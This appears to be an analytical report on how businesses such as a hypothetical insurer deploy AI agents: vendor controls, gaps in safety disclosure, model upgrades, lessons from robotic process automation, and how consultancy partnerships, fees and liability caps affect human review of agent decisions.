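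ServiceNow, whose software runs IT help desks and other internal services, sells autonomy and control together. This year it began offering fully autonomous agents, starting with first-level IT support, and TechTarget reports that it promised strong platform controls alongside them. These include the AI Control Tower, a central system for governing agents, and a "kill switch", which Fortune (2026) describes. The AI Agent Index adds that ServiceNow's agents can seek approval before continuing, and that a panel of decision logs lets users monitor several agents at once. In a guide for ServiceNow customers, Dmytriiev, Shyshkova and Eggenschwiler distinguish agents that do a whole job from those that do a single task. Our insurer could use that distinction to limit each agent's permissions, for example by letting one agent check the weather but not access payments.

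OpenAI's AgentKit offers optional guardrail modules. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a newer platform for businesses that it sells partly through consultancies. Frontier gives each agent its own identity and explicit permissions, which the customer has to decide.

### What developers disclose about safety

An insurer that wanted to make up for weak defaults by choosing a thoroughly tested agent would find little public information to guide the choice. For each of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, test results and outside audits. They found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 items.

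| Type of agent | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms (13) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications (12) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers therefore disclose the least about the products that companies are most likely to build on. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information on third-party testing. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. This matters to the insurer because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it can make payments.

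Ways to stop an agent are better documented. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none despite acting autonomously: HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A claims handler who suspects a fault during a storm would then have to halt good claims along with bad ones, and might hesitate too long.

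The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". That fairly describes what developers publish, but may not describe what they do. The researchers relied on public material and correspondence and ran no tests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Their Index found nothing on how customers monitor Agentforce's individual runs, although Salesforce had announced a monitoring dashboard, the Command Center, in June 2025. A large insurer can ask a vendor for unpublished test results before signing a contract, but a small one usually has to rely on the public record or its adviser.

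Enterprise platforms publish certificates for information security and data protection. These are useful, but they cover how a vendor looks after data, and the insurer can't learn from them how often an agent will pay for food that never spoiled. In HubSpot's case, Staufer and colleagues point out that the deployed agent is a joint product of the vendor and the customer. Neither can test all of it alone, because the vendor can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

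### When the model changes

Setting up an agent platform is like setting up an ERP system with fewer settings filled in, but the agents' behaviour is less predictable once they are running. An ERP system's configuration fixes its behaviour, so one that rejects invoices above a certain sum will keep rejecting them, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same claim on different days. Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's president, told Fortune that companies confuse AI models, which generate answers, with the workflows that run a business and have to be right every time.

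ServiceNow sells workflows, so this view suits its business, but it leads to useful advice. Our insurer could write "never pay more than A$500" in the agent's instructions, but the limit would then depend on how the model interprets that sentence. A limit built into the payment workflow blocks any larger payment, whatever the agent requests, so the table above puts it there.

The vendor may also replace the model. Microsoft automatically upgrades the models behind Copilot Studio agents and lets customers keep the old one for 30 days. In October 2025, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the default for most customers, and Microsoft kept the older model available until 26 November for those who asked. This spring, customers with agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a month for testing before the move to Sonnet 4.6, which was due to begin on 30 May according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of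 Microsoft's notice. Atlassian also gave its customers a test period and suggested duplicating an agent to try the new model on the copy.

Others give less warning. In a release note dated 18 February, UiPath (2026), which sells automation software, told customers that Claude Sonnet 3.5 would be retired on 27 February and that their agents would switch to Sonnet 4.5. UiPath presents the switch as a way to avoid disruption. It does keep the agents running, but any change in their judgment may be harder to notice than an outage.

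Showing that a replacement's error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 reviews with no errors. At four minutes each, that is 200 hours, or 25 working days for one person. Thirty days' notice gives only about 21 working days, and UiPath's customers had seven. To finish in seven, the insurer would have needed four handlers working only on the reviews.

A cheaper method is to keep a set of past claims with settled answers and run the new model on all of them. If its decisions differ from the old model's on 2% of 3,000 claims, handlers have 60 to review, which takes about four hours. This won't test the model on new kinds of fraud, which old claims don't include, and some of the settled answers will be wrong.

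Limits in the workflow don't remove the need for these tests. Suppose an upgrade raises the share of bad payments from 1% to 3%. With 1,200 payments a day averaging A$250, that adds 24 bad payments and A$6,000 in daily losses, or roughly A$180,000 a month. Every payment is below the A$500 limit, and the daily total looks normal because the added losses are only 2% of the A$300,000 the agent normally pays out each day.

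An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody has touched the model or the settings. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that follows its instructions but retrieves a policy the company has replaced. If an insurer lowers its cover for spoiled food but leaves the old document where the agent can find it, the agent may keep paying the old amount.

ERP vendors also released upgrades, which caused plenty of trouble, but a client that had learned to run its system could often stop using consultants and keep the same process for years. Our insurer will have to repeat its tests whenever its vendor retires a model, which may happen several times a year. Unless its own staff learn to run those tests during the set-up, while the integrator is still there to teach them, it will have to hire the integrator again for each new model.

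## Software robots as digital workers

Much of this happened before, in the 2010s, when companies gave office work to robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed steps on screen as a clerk would. Many of the same firms sold it and advised on it, and they also described it as a kind of workforce. Auditors have since checked what some of these robots achieved and who was watching them, so RPA is the closest available test of the advice that companies now get about AI agents. (Some products sold as agents are still RPA underneath, which is one form of agent washing.)

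### How a software robot works

An RPA robot has its own username and password and uses the same screens as a member of staff. At our insurer, a robot could log in to the claims system, copy a policy number, look it up in the policy system and compare the claim with the limit. If the policy is active and the claim is below A$500, the robot enters a payment. Otherwise it puts the claim in a queue for a handler. The underlying systems stay as they are. Staff set up the robot by arranging icons for its steps. *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) reports that people with no programming experience can learn to do this within a few weeks.

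A robot works only as long as the screens it uses and the rules it follows stay the same. *Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a large European energy company whose staff had to reconfigure a robot whenever a system it used gained a new button or menu item. The rules must also cover things that nobody would need to tell a person, such as that "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" are the same place. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) recounts that when the British mobile operator took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered more than once and the robot shipped them several phones. An AI agent would probably find the new button and might query the second order, but when an agent does something odd, staff have no list of rules to check for the cause.

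### The "digital workforce"

Jason Kingdon, chairman of the RPA vendor Blue Prism, told Willcocks and colleagues that a robot is "in principle" another employee. He argued that companies' existing rules about which staff may open which systems apply to a robot from the start. In an interview with the vendor UiPath, EY's Chris Lamberton praised a "robotic workforce" for adapting quickly. He estimated that if a process changes in an office of 100 people, 20 may struggle with it for days or weeks.

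Consultancies also used the comparison to argue about who should manage the robots. In EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), Lamberton argued that the IT department doesn't manage a company's clerks and so shouldn't manage its "virtual workforce" either. EY wanted a central business team, a "center of excellence", to choose the processes and run the robots, while IT supplied the infrastructure and shared in governance. It also thought that most software delivery methods required too many documents and approvals for RPA. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* proposed "machine resources" departments, modelled on human resources, and advised companies to manage robots as digital workers rather than "like an ERP or core system". Both firms treated the comparison with staff as a reason to apply fewer of the controls that companies normally apply to software.

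At the energy company, for example, the central team had nine people, including four who built robots and two controllers who ran them. The 300 robots did the work of about 600 staff. An executive at the vendor pointed out that two controllers had replaced seven to ten managers. But the controllers mainly scheduled the work and looked out for anomalies, while other staff dealt with any case that needed judgement. AI agents make some of those judgements themselves, so the ratio of controllers to robots is a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise.

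### Returns on robots

Mary Lacity and Leslie Willcocks, professors who study outsourcing, wrote the best-known case studies of RPA. The one closest to our insurer is *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015), about a company that processes premiums and claims for the London insurance market.

| Company | Robots | Work they did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
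| O2 | More than 160 | 400,000–500,000 transactions a month | 650–800% return over three years |
| Xchanging | 27 | 14 processes | Savings of 11–30%, depending on the process |
| Energy company | 300 | About 1 million transactions a month | 200% return in one year |

Willcocks said in the McKinsey interview *The value of robotic process automation* that first-year returns ranged from 30% to 200% across 16 cases. Blue Prism sponsored the research behind the three studies in the table, and the O2 study puts its results first "to convince potential RPA adopters". These are successful companies, so their returns are weak evidence of what a typical buyer would get.

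Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Lacity and colleagues write that the energy company's projects cut costs by 200% on average, but costs can't fall by more than 100%. If they mean a 200% return, a typical project would have paid for itself in about four months, not the 12 months they report. The company also approved only projects with a projected gain of 200%, so the figure may be a target that managers later reported as a result.

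If O2's savings were steady and paid back its investment in 12 months, its return over three years would be 200%. A three-year return of 650% would require much larger savings in the later years. That is possible, because O2 expanded from 20 robots to more than 160 and had timed its processes precisely for years. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016) reports annual returns of up to 200%.

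O2 also compared RPA with a conventional system that its IT department could build about as quickly. It projected a gain of nearly £1 million over three years from RPA and no gain from the alternative. The difference came from staff costs. O2 counted the IT developers' time on the conventional system as an expense, but the back office could reassign its own staff to RPA without affecting its budget. The comparison favoured RPA because it left out the cost of their time.

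US government auditors, who had nothing to sell, found much smaller gains. The housing department, HUD, reported that 14 robots saved 13,644 hours a year. Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023) reports that HUD's inspector general found seven distinct robots saving 1,015 hours, a little over half of one full-time job. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, claimed savings of more than 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general called that figure unreliable because GSA had not checked the savings with the people who used the robots or tracked what the robots cost. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* later found that GSA had dealt with these problems. Two agencies are not a representative sample either, but an insurer can learn from them to check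 reported savings with its claims handlers.

### Where the failure and scaling figures come from

The claim that 30 to 50% of first RPA projects fail comes from EY, which wrote in 2016 that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" fail. EY didn't define failure or say how many projects the figure covered. Clients also often called EY in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it would have seen a disproportionate number of failures.

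This could distort the figure a lot. If 100 of 1,000 first projects failed, and EY worked on 60 of the failures and 90 of the successes, EY would see a failure rate of 40%, although the true rate would be 10%. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the figure to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". EY's original list of causes is more useful than its percentage. One was that companies forgot to decide who would run the robots once they were live.

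The other well-known figure is Deloitte's finding that only 3% of organizations had scaled up to 50 or more robots. It comes from a 2017 online survey of 424 respondents, so 3% is about 13 of them. The figure is a share of everyone who answered, including people who had never heard of RPA, though it is easily mistaken for a share of the companies that had adopted it.

| Compared with | Share of respondents in this group | Of these, share with 50 or more robots |
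|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 100% | 3% |
| Those who had at least investigated RPA or built a trial | 53% | About 6% |
| Those with at least a pilot of six robots | 23% | About 13% |
| Those with more than ten robots | 11% | About 27% |

More than a quarter of the companies that had gone beyond a pilot were operating at scale. A year later, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* put the share of organizations operating at scale at 4%. The same survey covered 530 business leaders, and Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results* reports that 95% of the organizations that had implemented RPA said it had improved productivity. Having fewer than 50 robots isn't a failure, and Xchanging, for example, had 27. The scaling figures are consistent with many companies finding a few useful jobs for robots and then stopping.

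### Controls for robots and for agents

Companies that used RPA developed routines for controlling it, and some of these suit AI agents better than others. The last column of this table is an inference from how the two technologies work.

| Control | With a software robot | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending exceptions to staff | A case that no rule covers goes to a person | The agent can produce an answer to almost any case, so the limits and flags must be outside it |
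| A separate account and password | Staff can see which robot did what | Just as useful, but permissions must be narrower, because the agent may use anything the account can open |
| Change management | Staff retest the robot when a screen or rule changes | Staff must also retest when the model, instructions or reference documents change |
| An inventory | Lists each robot, its systems and its owner | Works much the same way once the company has decided what counts as one agent |
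| Activity logs | Record the steps, which staff can compare with the rules | Must also record the documents the agent used and what it did with them |

Sending exceptions to staff is the routine that depends most on fixed steps. Xchanging's robots completed 93% of cases and left about 7% to people. At Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, robots completed 98% of initial mortgage assessments but only 70% of the work on maturing savings accounts, as managers had expected. A company doesn't need to build a way to spot these cases, because a robot can't continue without a matching rule. But this catches only cases that no rule covers. O2's duplicate iPhone orders matched a rule, so they went through.

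The practice of giving software robots separate accounts carries over well to AI agents. During O2's first trial, the robot processed transactions so quickly that the fraud team went looking for an intruder. The manager in charge, Wayne Butterfield, had not told the IT department about the trial and nearly lost his job. The alarm was justified, because no clerk could have worked at that speed. Our insurer could set a similar alarm for an agent that suddenly pays ten times as many claims as usual, and it would detect the surge whether it came from a storm, a fault or fraud.

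US government policy requires the identities of digital workers to be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". GSA's *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021) warns that agencies often reuse their process for people, which may not suit software. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* offers a four-step process instead. Federal News Network explains that each robot should have a sponsor, usually an executive who is accountable for it, and a custodian who oversees it day to day.

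GSA had strict rules for its own robots too, but it didn't follow them. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) covers 119 active robots and 24 retired ones. GSA's policy called for automatic alerts if a robot handled more data than it should, but nobody built them. Custodians had to review the logs every week without having access to them. GSA didn't complete the annual reviews of each robot either. Managers called many of the policy's requirements unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA removed the requirements for alerts, log reviews and annual reviews.

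Auditors also checked the security plans of 16 systems that robots used, and seven of the plans didn't mention robots. When GSA retired a robot, it was supposed to withdraw the custodians' access within 14 days, but it missed this deadline for 55 of 56 custodians. Almost ten months later, some could still use a retired robot that handled social security numbers. The auditors reported poor controls and a risk of exposure, but not an actual leak.

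GSA's managers may have been right that the rules were unrealistic, but in that case they needed rules that staff could follow. An insurer is likely to have the same trouble with agents, whose logs take longer to read than a robot's. It could start by checking that everyone who is supposed to review a log can open it. Software can do some of the monitoring. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA* describes "supervisory bots" that raise an alarm when other robots seem to have problems.

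### What counts as one agent

Comparing AI agents to workers is now common. OpenAI calls the agents it offers businesses "AI coworkers", and the agents in Allianz's food-claims system have names that sound like job titles, such as planner and audit agent. McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels, said on a podcast that the firm's workforce of 60,000 consisted of 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he then gave a figure closer to 25,000 agents at a trade show in January 2026, and that a company representative confirmed it. Sternfels expected the firm to have as many agents as people by the end of the year.

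By that count, agents make up 38% of McKinsey's workforce. But the firm said that AI had saved 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in a year. At 1,800 hours per person, that is the working time of about 830 people, or 2% of its human staff. The saving comes to 60 hours a year for each of the 25,000 agents, whereas each robot at the energy company did the work of two people. The estimate is rough, because the agents may save time on other tasks and there were fewer of them earlier on. A board that heard only the number of agents would probably overestimate how much of the firm's work they do.

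RPA had the same problem, even though it had a clear unit. In Blue Prism's terms, one robot was one software licence. But Xchanging set up its robots so that any of them could run any process, so the number of robots showed how much work could run at once, not how many processes the company had automated. Deloitte describes a bank where 150 well-planned robots did the work of at least 400 people, while a competitor needed about 500 robots to do the same amount. Judged by the number of robots, the less efficient bank looked more than three times as advanced. *RPA Implementation* (2021), from the software company CMC Global, cites a newer Deloitte survey in which 13% of organizations had 51 or more "automations". One robot can run several automations, so that figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 3%.

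AI agents are even harder to count. Suppose our insurer copies Allianz's design and has seven agents working on each claim, with 200 claims in progress after a storm. It could report one system, seven agents or 1,400 running copies. The right number depends on the control. The inventory needs seven entries, because each agent has its own instructions and permissions. The daily spending cap should apply to the whole system, because 200 separate caps would not limit the total. Whoever monitors the work needs to know about all 1,400 copies.

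### When managers treat software as staff

Thinking of an agent as a new employee can lead a manager to ask good questions, such as who supervises it, which systems it needs, when someone will review its work, and who will close its accounts when it is no longer needed. GSA's auditors found failures in these routines, so the comparison would have helped the agency if it had acted on it.

The comparison with human workers is less helpful for setting limits. With a limit of A$500 a claim, a junior handler who settles 40 claims a day can pay out at most A$20,000 a day, but an agent that settles 1,200 could pay out A$600,000. Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistake, whereas human handlers make different ones. Lamberton was right that a company can retrain all its robots at once, but doing so can also introduce the same error into all of them.

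The comparison is most misleading on accountability. At Xchanging, Ann Manning called the robot that worked on her claims process Henry, and said it was programmed with 400 decisions, "all from my brain". If the robot closed a claim wrongly, Xchanging could find the rule responsible and ask Manning about it. An AI agent may make a decision that nobody at the company wrote down or considered. It can't explain itself to a regulator as an employee would, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on it, so a person has to answer for what it does.

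Experiments suggest that presenting a machine as humanlike affects both trust and blame. In *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), people using a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice than when it drove the same way without them. They also blamed it less for a crash caused by another driver. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein and colleagues, 2020), people held an artist less responsible when the AI system the artist had used was described as more like a person than as a tool.

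Neither experiment involved business software, and a claims handler who uses an agent every day may stop noticing what it is called. But if the effect carries over, calling a claims agent a coworker could make handlers check it less carefully and make its manager seem less responsible for a bad payment. Our insurer could test this cheaply by giving two groups of handlers the same claims and planted mistakes. One group would be told that the recommendations came from "Poppy, your claims colleague", and the other that they came from the claims software.

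## How alliances, fees and contracts affect the choice of controls

When an insurer's AI agent pays a claim it should have refused, contracts determine how much of the loss falls on the firms that recommended, built or run the agent. A firm that loses little from such a mistake, and earns more when the agent handles more claims, has only a weak reason to recommend careful checks. Its partnerships with AI laboratories may also influence which agent it recommends.

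### Partnerships between advisers and AI laboratories

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group. Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, its AI model, and that the two companies would fund a centre for designing new products. Their first joint product, for chief information officers, combines the programming agent Claude Code with an Accenture method for measuring how much the client gains from it. The client therefore gets both the tool and the evidence of its value from firms that profit if the tool looks good.

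OpenAI followed in February with multi-year partnerships. According to its *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and BCG advise clients' leaders on strategy and on reorganizing work around Frontier, OpenAI's platform for agents. Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to clients' systems. Each firm is setting up a dedicated practice with certified staff, and OpenAI gives the firms technical help, information about its product plans and access to its researchers. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company turned to consultancies because they already have deep relationships with the companies it wants to reach.

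In May, both laboratories also set up companies of their own to do this work.

| Date | Who is involved | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Accenture and Anthropic | About 30,000 staff trained, a joint business group and a jointly funded centre |
| February 2026 | OpenAI with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini | Multi-year partnerships, dedicated practices and certified teams |
| May 2026 | Anthropic with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | A services company, named Ode in July, with about $1.5 billion in committed capital |
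| May 2026 | OpenAI with 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators | The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, with more than $4 billion |
| Expected by the end of 2026 | Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg | A European consultancy with offices in London and Berlin |

KPMG also has a partnership with Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) covered in May. The Hg venture is less certain than the others. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic and Hg both declined to comment.

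McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have gone beyond partnership and invested in the Deployment Company, according to OpenAI (2026), although it may compete with them for clients. The announcement doesn't give the size of their stakes, but a small stake would be a weak reason to steer a client towards OpenAI. If McKinsey owned 1% of the Deployment Company, a project that earned the company $1 million in profit would be worth $10,000 to McKinsey, probably far less than McKinsey would make by winning the project itself.

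Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", meaning that they use Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models where they can't (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a small consultancy whose eleven-month partnership with OpenAI ended when Ode bought it (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*). A client that had hired Fractional AI as an OpenAI partner would then have had an adviser owned by OpenAI's main rival.

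### How far several partnerships protect a client

The large consultancies work with several AI laboratories. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four of OpenAI's alliance partners had earlier deals with rivals such as Anthropic, Mistral and Google. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that they also earn money installing products from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which OpenAI's Frontier could displace. McKinsey describes its partnerships as an "open ecosystem" that gives clients the best innovation from many providers.

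This defence is fair when it comes to the choice of vendor. A firm that can install five products loses little if the client prefers one over another, and it can compare them from experience. The 30,000 people training on Claude are only about 4% of Accenture's staff. A client's team may still know one product much better than the others, so our insurer should ask which products the people assigned to its project have installed.

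A consultancy with several AI partners has less reason to favor any one partner's agent, but its advice about how much autonomy to give the agent is much less protected. An insurance broker who works with ten insurers may be impartial among them, but still earns nothing if the customer decides not to buy insurance. Similarly, each of the consultancy's partners would sell more if our insurer used an agent for all its claims than if it kept handlers on the difficult ones.

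A partnership can also affect the schedule. McKinsey says its alliance with OpenAI aims to take clients from choosing a use to a "secure, governed" deployment "in weeks, not months". To finish its 3,000 test reviews that quickly, our insurer would have to assign several handlers from the start. McKinsey also promises a "tight feedback loop" between deployments and OpenAI. That could help OpenAI fix faults clients find, but the insurer should decide in advance what information about its claims may leave the company.

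Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, can have a stake in both an AI services firm and its clients. Ode's backers own hundreds of companies, which *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls a "built-in client pipeline". If Blackstone owned our insurer and the insurer hired Ode, Blackstone would share in Ode's profits but would also lose money when the agent paid bad claims.

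That second interest is a safeguard most advisers lack. It protects less against rare faults, because a private equity owner usually plans to sell and may do so before one occurs. Lichtenberg also reports that 85% of buyers consider AI-enabled finance capabilities when they value a company, so the seller may gain more from a visible agent than from a careful approval step.

### What each kind of fee rewards

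Consultancies' traditional hourly fees suited short projects with a few experienced people. CIO's *It's Time to Take Control* describes how firms kept billing by the hour when they took on enormous software projects with vague scopes and no clear end. John Parkinson, a technologist at the consultancy Cap Gemini Ernst & Young, told the magazine that Western companies had spent more than $300 billion on enterprise resource planning (ERP) since the mid-1990s and couldn't say they had recovered the money.

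Clients now want a share of the money consultants save by using AI. Greg Meyers, chief digital and technology officer at the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, has pressed advisers to cut their prices or switch to fixed or performance-related fees. In The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, Meyers accepts that advisers may earn higher margins, provided his company also benefits from lower costs.

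Some buyers suspect that outcome-based fees will keep those savings from them. The head of consulting procurement at a large British-based multinational told Source Global Research that talk of outcomes was "just an attempt to shield us" from falling costs. Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours at A$300 an hour, and AI reduces it to 400 hours. Under hourly billing, the bill falls from A$300,000 to A$120,000. If the consultancy instead charges A$300,000 for the result, the client may still be happy to pay that for a good one, but the consultancy keeps the whole A$180,000 saving.

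Fees also affect how advisers treat controls. The table's last column is an inference from what each type of fee rewards, and a conscientious firm could behave better under any type.

| What the client pays for | How the firm earns more | Likely effect on review by claims handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | More staff or a longer project | The firm has little reason to cut checks and may add unnecessary ones |
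| A finished project at a fixed price | Finishing with less work | Testing may suffer unless the contract specifies it |
| Licences or tokens | More use of the software | The firm may prefer checks by a second agent to checks by people |
| Each resolved case | More cases closed without a person | The firm may send fewer cases to handlers |
| A share of savings | Larger measured savings | Review looks like a cost unless the savings account for mistakes |

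Clients complain most about hourly billing, but it is in one respect the safest fee arrangement for controls, because an integrator that bills for testing has no reason to skip it. Salesforce, by contrast, offers a support agent for which it charges only when the agent resolves an issue by itself, and nothing if the customer asks for a person. Salesforce therefore earns more when fewer customers reach a person.

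*Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), explains when it makes sense to base a consultant's fee on hours or on results. A client can't see how hard a consultant works, so it has to pay according to signals such as these. In their model, the more reliable signal should get more weight in the fee. If hours are four times as noisy a sign of effort as results, measured by variance, results should get four times the weight.

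Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos argue that when consultants use AI behind the scenes, it makes their hours a less reliable measure of the work. When consultants leave an agent running at the client, its logs make results easier to measure. But better logs can't show whether the agent or something else caused a result. If an insurer's costs fall after a mild winter with few power cuts, even a perfect record of every claim won't show how much of the saving came from the consultant's work. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect mixed fees, based on both hours and results, to last wherever causes are hard to separate.

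The paper illustrates its theoretical argument with public examples but doesn't claim to have tested it. It discloses discussions with three Accenture executives and Accenture funding for Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford, though not for this study. The model also treats effort as a single quantity. But an adviser to our insurer has to divide its effort between reducing costs and preventing mistakes, and a fee that rewards only cost reduction could draw effort away from preventing mistakes.

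That risk is considerable, because savings are the easiest result to measure. Tom Rodenhauser of the research firm Kennedy Intelligence says in City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups* that clients want higher revenue, higher profit or lower costs, but that "the only truly measurable one is cost containment".

A dispute between the British telecoms company BT and a consultancy called Magenta netLogic shows another way such fees can work against controls. Magenta claimed it would have received 10–20% of the savings from its cost-cutting recommendations, and it sued BT for up to £80 million for not carrying them all out. BT rejected the claim and said the plan was deeply flawed. If our insurer signed a similar contract and then kept a review that its adviser considered wasteful, it might face a claim for lost fees.

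### How common outcome-based fees are

Outcome-based fees are less common than the publicity about them suggests. According to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), McKinsey gets about a quarter of its fees this way, but fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay performance bonuses, a share Ode wants to raise. Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed price for a custom tool, which they own and may resell. Ode therefore earns no licence fee when the tool is used more, but Anthropic presumably earns money from tools that run on Claude.

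LogicGate, an Ode client that sells software for risk management and compliance, paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that reduced the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less. The fee didn't depend on this reduction, even though it could be measured.

Software vendors also use outcome-based fees less than their marketing implies. Bain looked at companies whose products were built around AI and at older software companies adding a charge for AI. Only about 10% charged for outcomes, while 55% charged for outputs and 35% for effort, such as computing use. Bain distinguishes outputs from outcomes by who carries the risk of poor quality. If our insurer pays for every claim the agent assesses, it is buying an output, because it pays the same for a wrong assessment as for a right one.

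Bain finds that outcome-based pricing has become established only in customer support, where both sides can see whether a conversation solved the problem. Even there the terms keep changing. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Intercom cut the price of its Fin agent from $2 to $0.99 per resolution and later changed what it charged for. Activant also cites a survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler in which only 7% of enterprises preferred outcome-based pricing. Buyers want to know next year's bill, but outcome-based fees can depend on events they can't predict, such as how many freezers will fail and lead to insurance claims.

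### Who pays for the review

Incentives matter most when the adviser also runs the work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026), Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are moving towards multi-year contracts to run clients' back offices. Some expect this work to bring in a fifth of their consulting revenue within a few years.

Suppose a firm runs our insurer's small claims for A$1 each and pays for any review out of that fee. The agent handles 1,200 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Each mistake costs A$100 on average, after the insurer has recovered what it can, so mistakes cost A$1 per claim handled. The system flags a tenth of payments for review, and handlers who cost A$60 an hour spend four minutes on each, so the review costs A$0.40 per claim handled. If the flagged payments contain 78% of the mistakes and the handlers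 catch 90% of those, the review prevents about 70% of the loss, or A$0.70 per claim.

The review is worth having, because it costs A$0.40 and prevents A$0.70 of losses. But the provider pays the whole A$0.40 and benefits only from preventing losses it would otherwise have to cover. If it covers a share *s* of the losses, the review saves it *s* × A$0.70. It will keep the review only if that is at least A$0.40, so *s* must be at least 0.40/0.70, or about 57%.

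| Provider's share of losses | Provider's cost per claim without review | Provider's cost per claim with review | What the provider gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A$0.00 | A$0.40 | Dropping the review |
| 30% | A$0.30 | A$0.49 | Dropping the review |
| 57% | A$0.57 | A$0.57 | Neither |
| 100% | A$1.00 | A$0.70 | Keeping the review |

A provider that covers 30% of the losses has a stake in the agent's accuracy, but it would still save money by dropping a review that the insurer needs. The simplest solution is for the insurer to employ the reviewers itself, because it then both pays for the review and benefits from it. It could instead require the review in the contract, but it would then have to check that the provider's reviewers do it properly, for instance by planting false claims, since the provider could comply by having them spend a few seconds on each payment.

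The provider is sometimes right to want less review. If the agent's error rate fell below about 0.6%, the review would prevent less than A$0.40 of losses per claim and would no longer be worth its cost to anyone. The insurer needs a reliable estimate of the error rate to tell whether a proposal to drop the review is justified by a better agent or only serves the provider's interest.

A fee based on savings leads to a similar problem. The review costs A$175,200 a year in handlers' time and prevents A$306,600 of losses. If an adviser receives 20% of any reduction in staff costs, it earns A$35,040 by recommending that the insurer drop the review. The insurer loses A$131,400 overall, before paying the adviser's fee.

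Subtracting the cost of bad payments from the savings would fix this only if the insurer found most of the bad payments. If it found half, the losses from dropping the review would appear to be A$153,300, less than the A$175,200 saved on handlers, so the adviser would still earn a fee for a harmful recommendation. The insurer would have to find at least 57% to eliminate that fee. An insurer negotiating such a contract should probably worry more about how it counts mistakes than about whether the adviser gets 15% or 20%.

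### Caps, disclaimers and indemnities

Contracts divide losses between the provider and the customer in several ways. A liability cap sets the most a provider must pay, often the fees from the previous 12 months or a fraction of them. Contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost customers. A disclaimer limits what the provider promises, and AI vendors typically warn that a model's output may be wrong and that the customer must check it. An indemnity commits one party to cover certain losses of the other. AI vendors often offer one for copyright claims over a model's output, but it wouldn't cover an insurer whose agent had paid a claim for food that hadn't spoiled.

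A cap can cancel the effect of a seemingly generous promise to cover losses. Suppose the provider agrees to cover 60% of losses, just enough to make the review worthwhile, but caps its payment at six months' fees (A$219,000).

| Provider's yearly cost | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of losses, no cap | A$262,800 | A$254,040 |
| 60% of losses, capped at A$219,000 | A$219,000 | A$254,040 |

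With the cap, the provider saves about A$35,000 a year by dropping the review. Dropping it would still be cheaper under the same cap if the provider had promised to cover every loss, because reviewing and paying for the remaining mistakes would cost it A$306,600.

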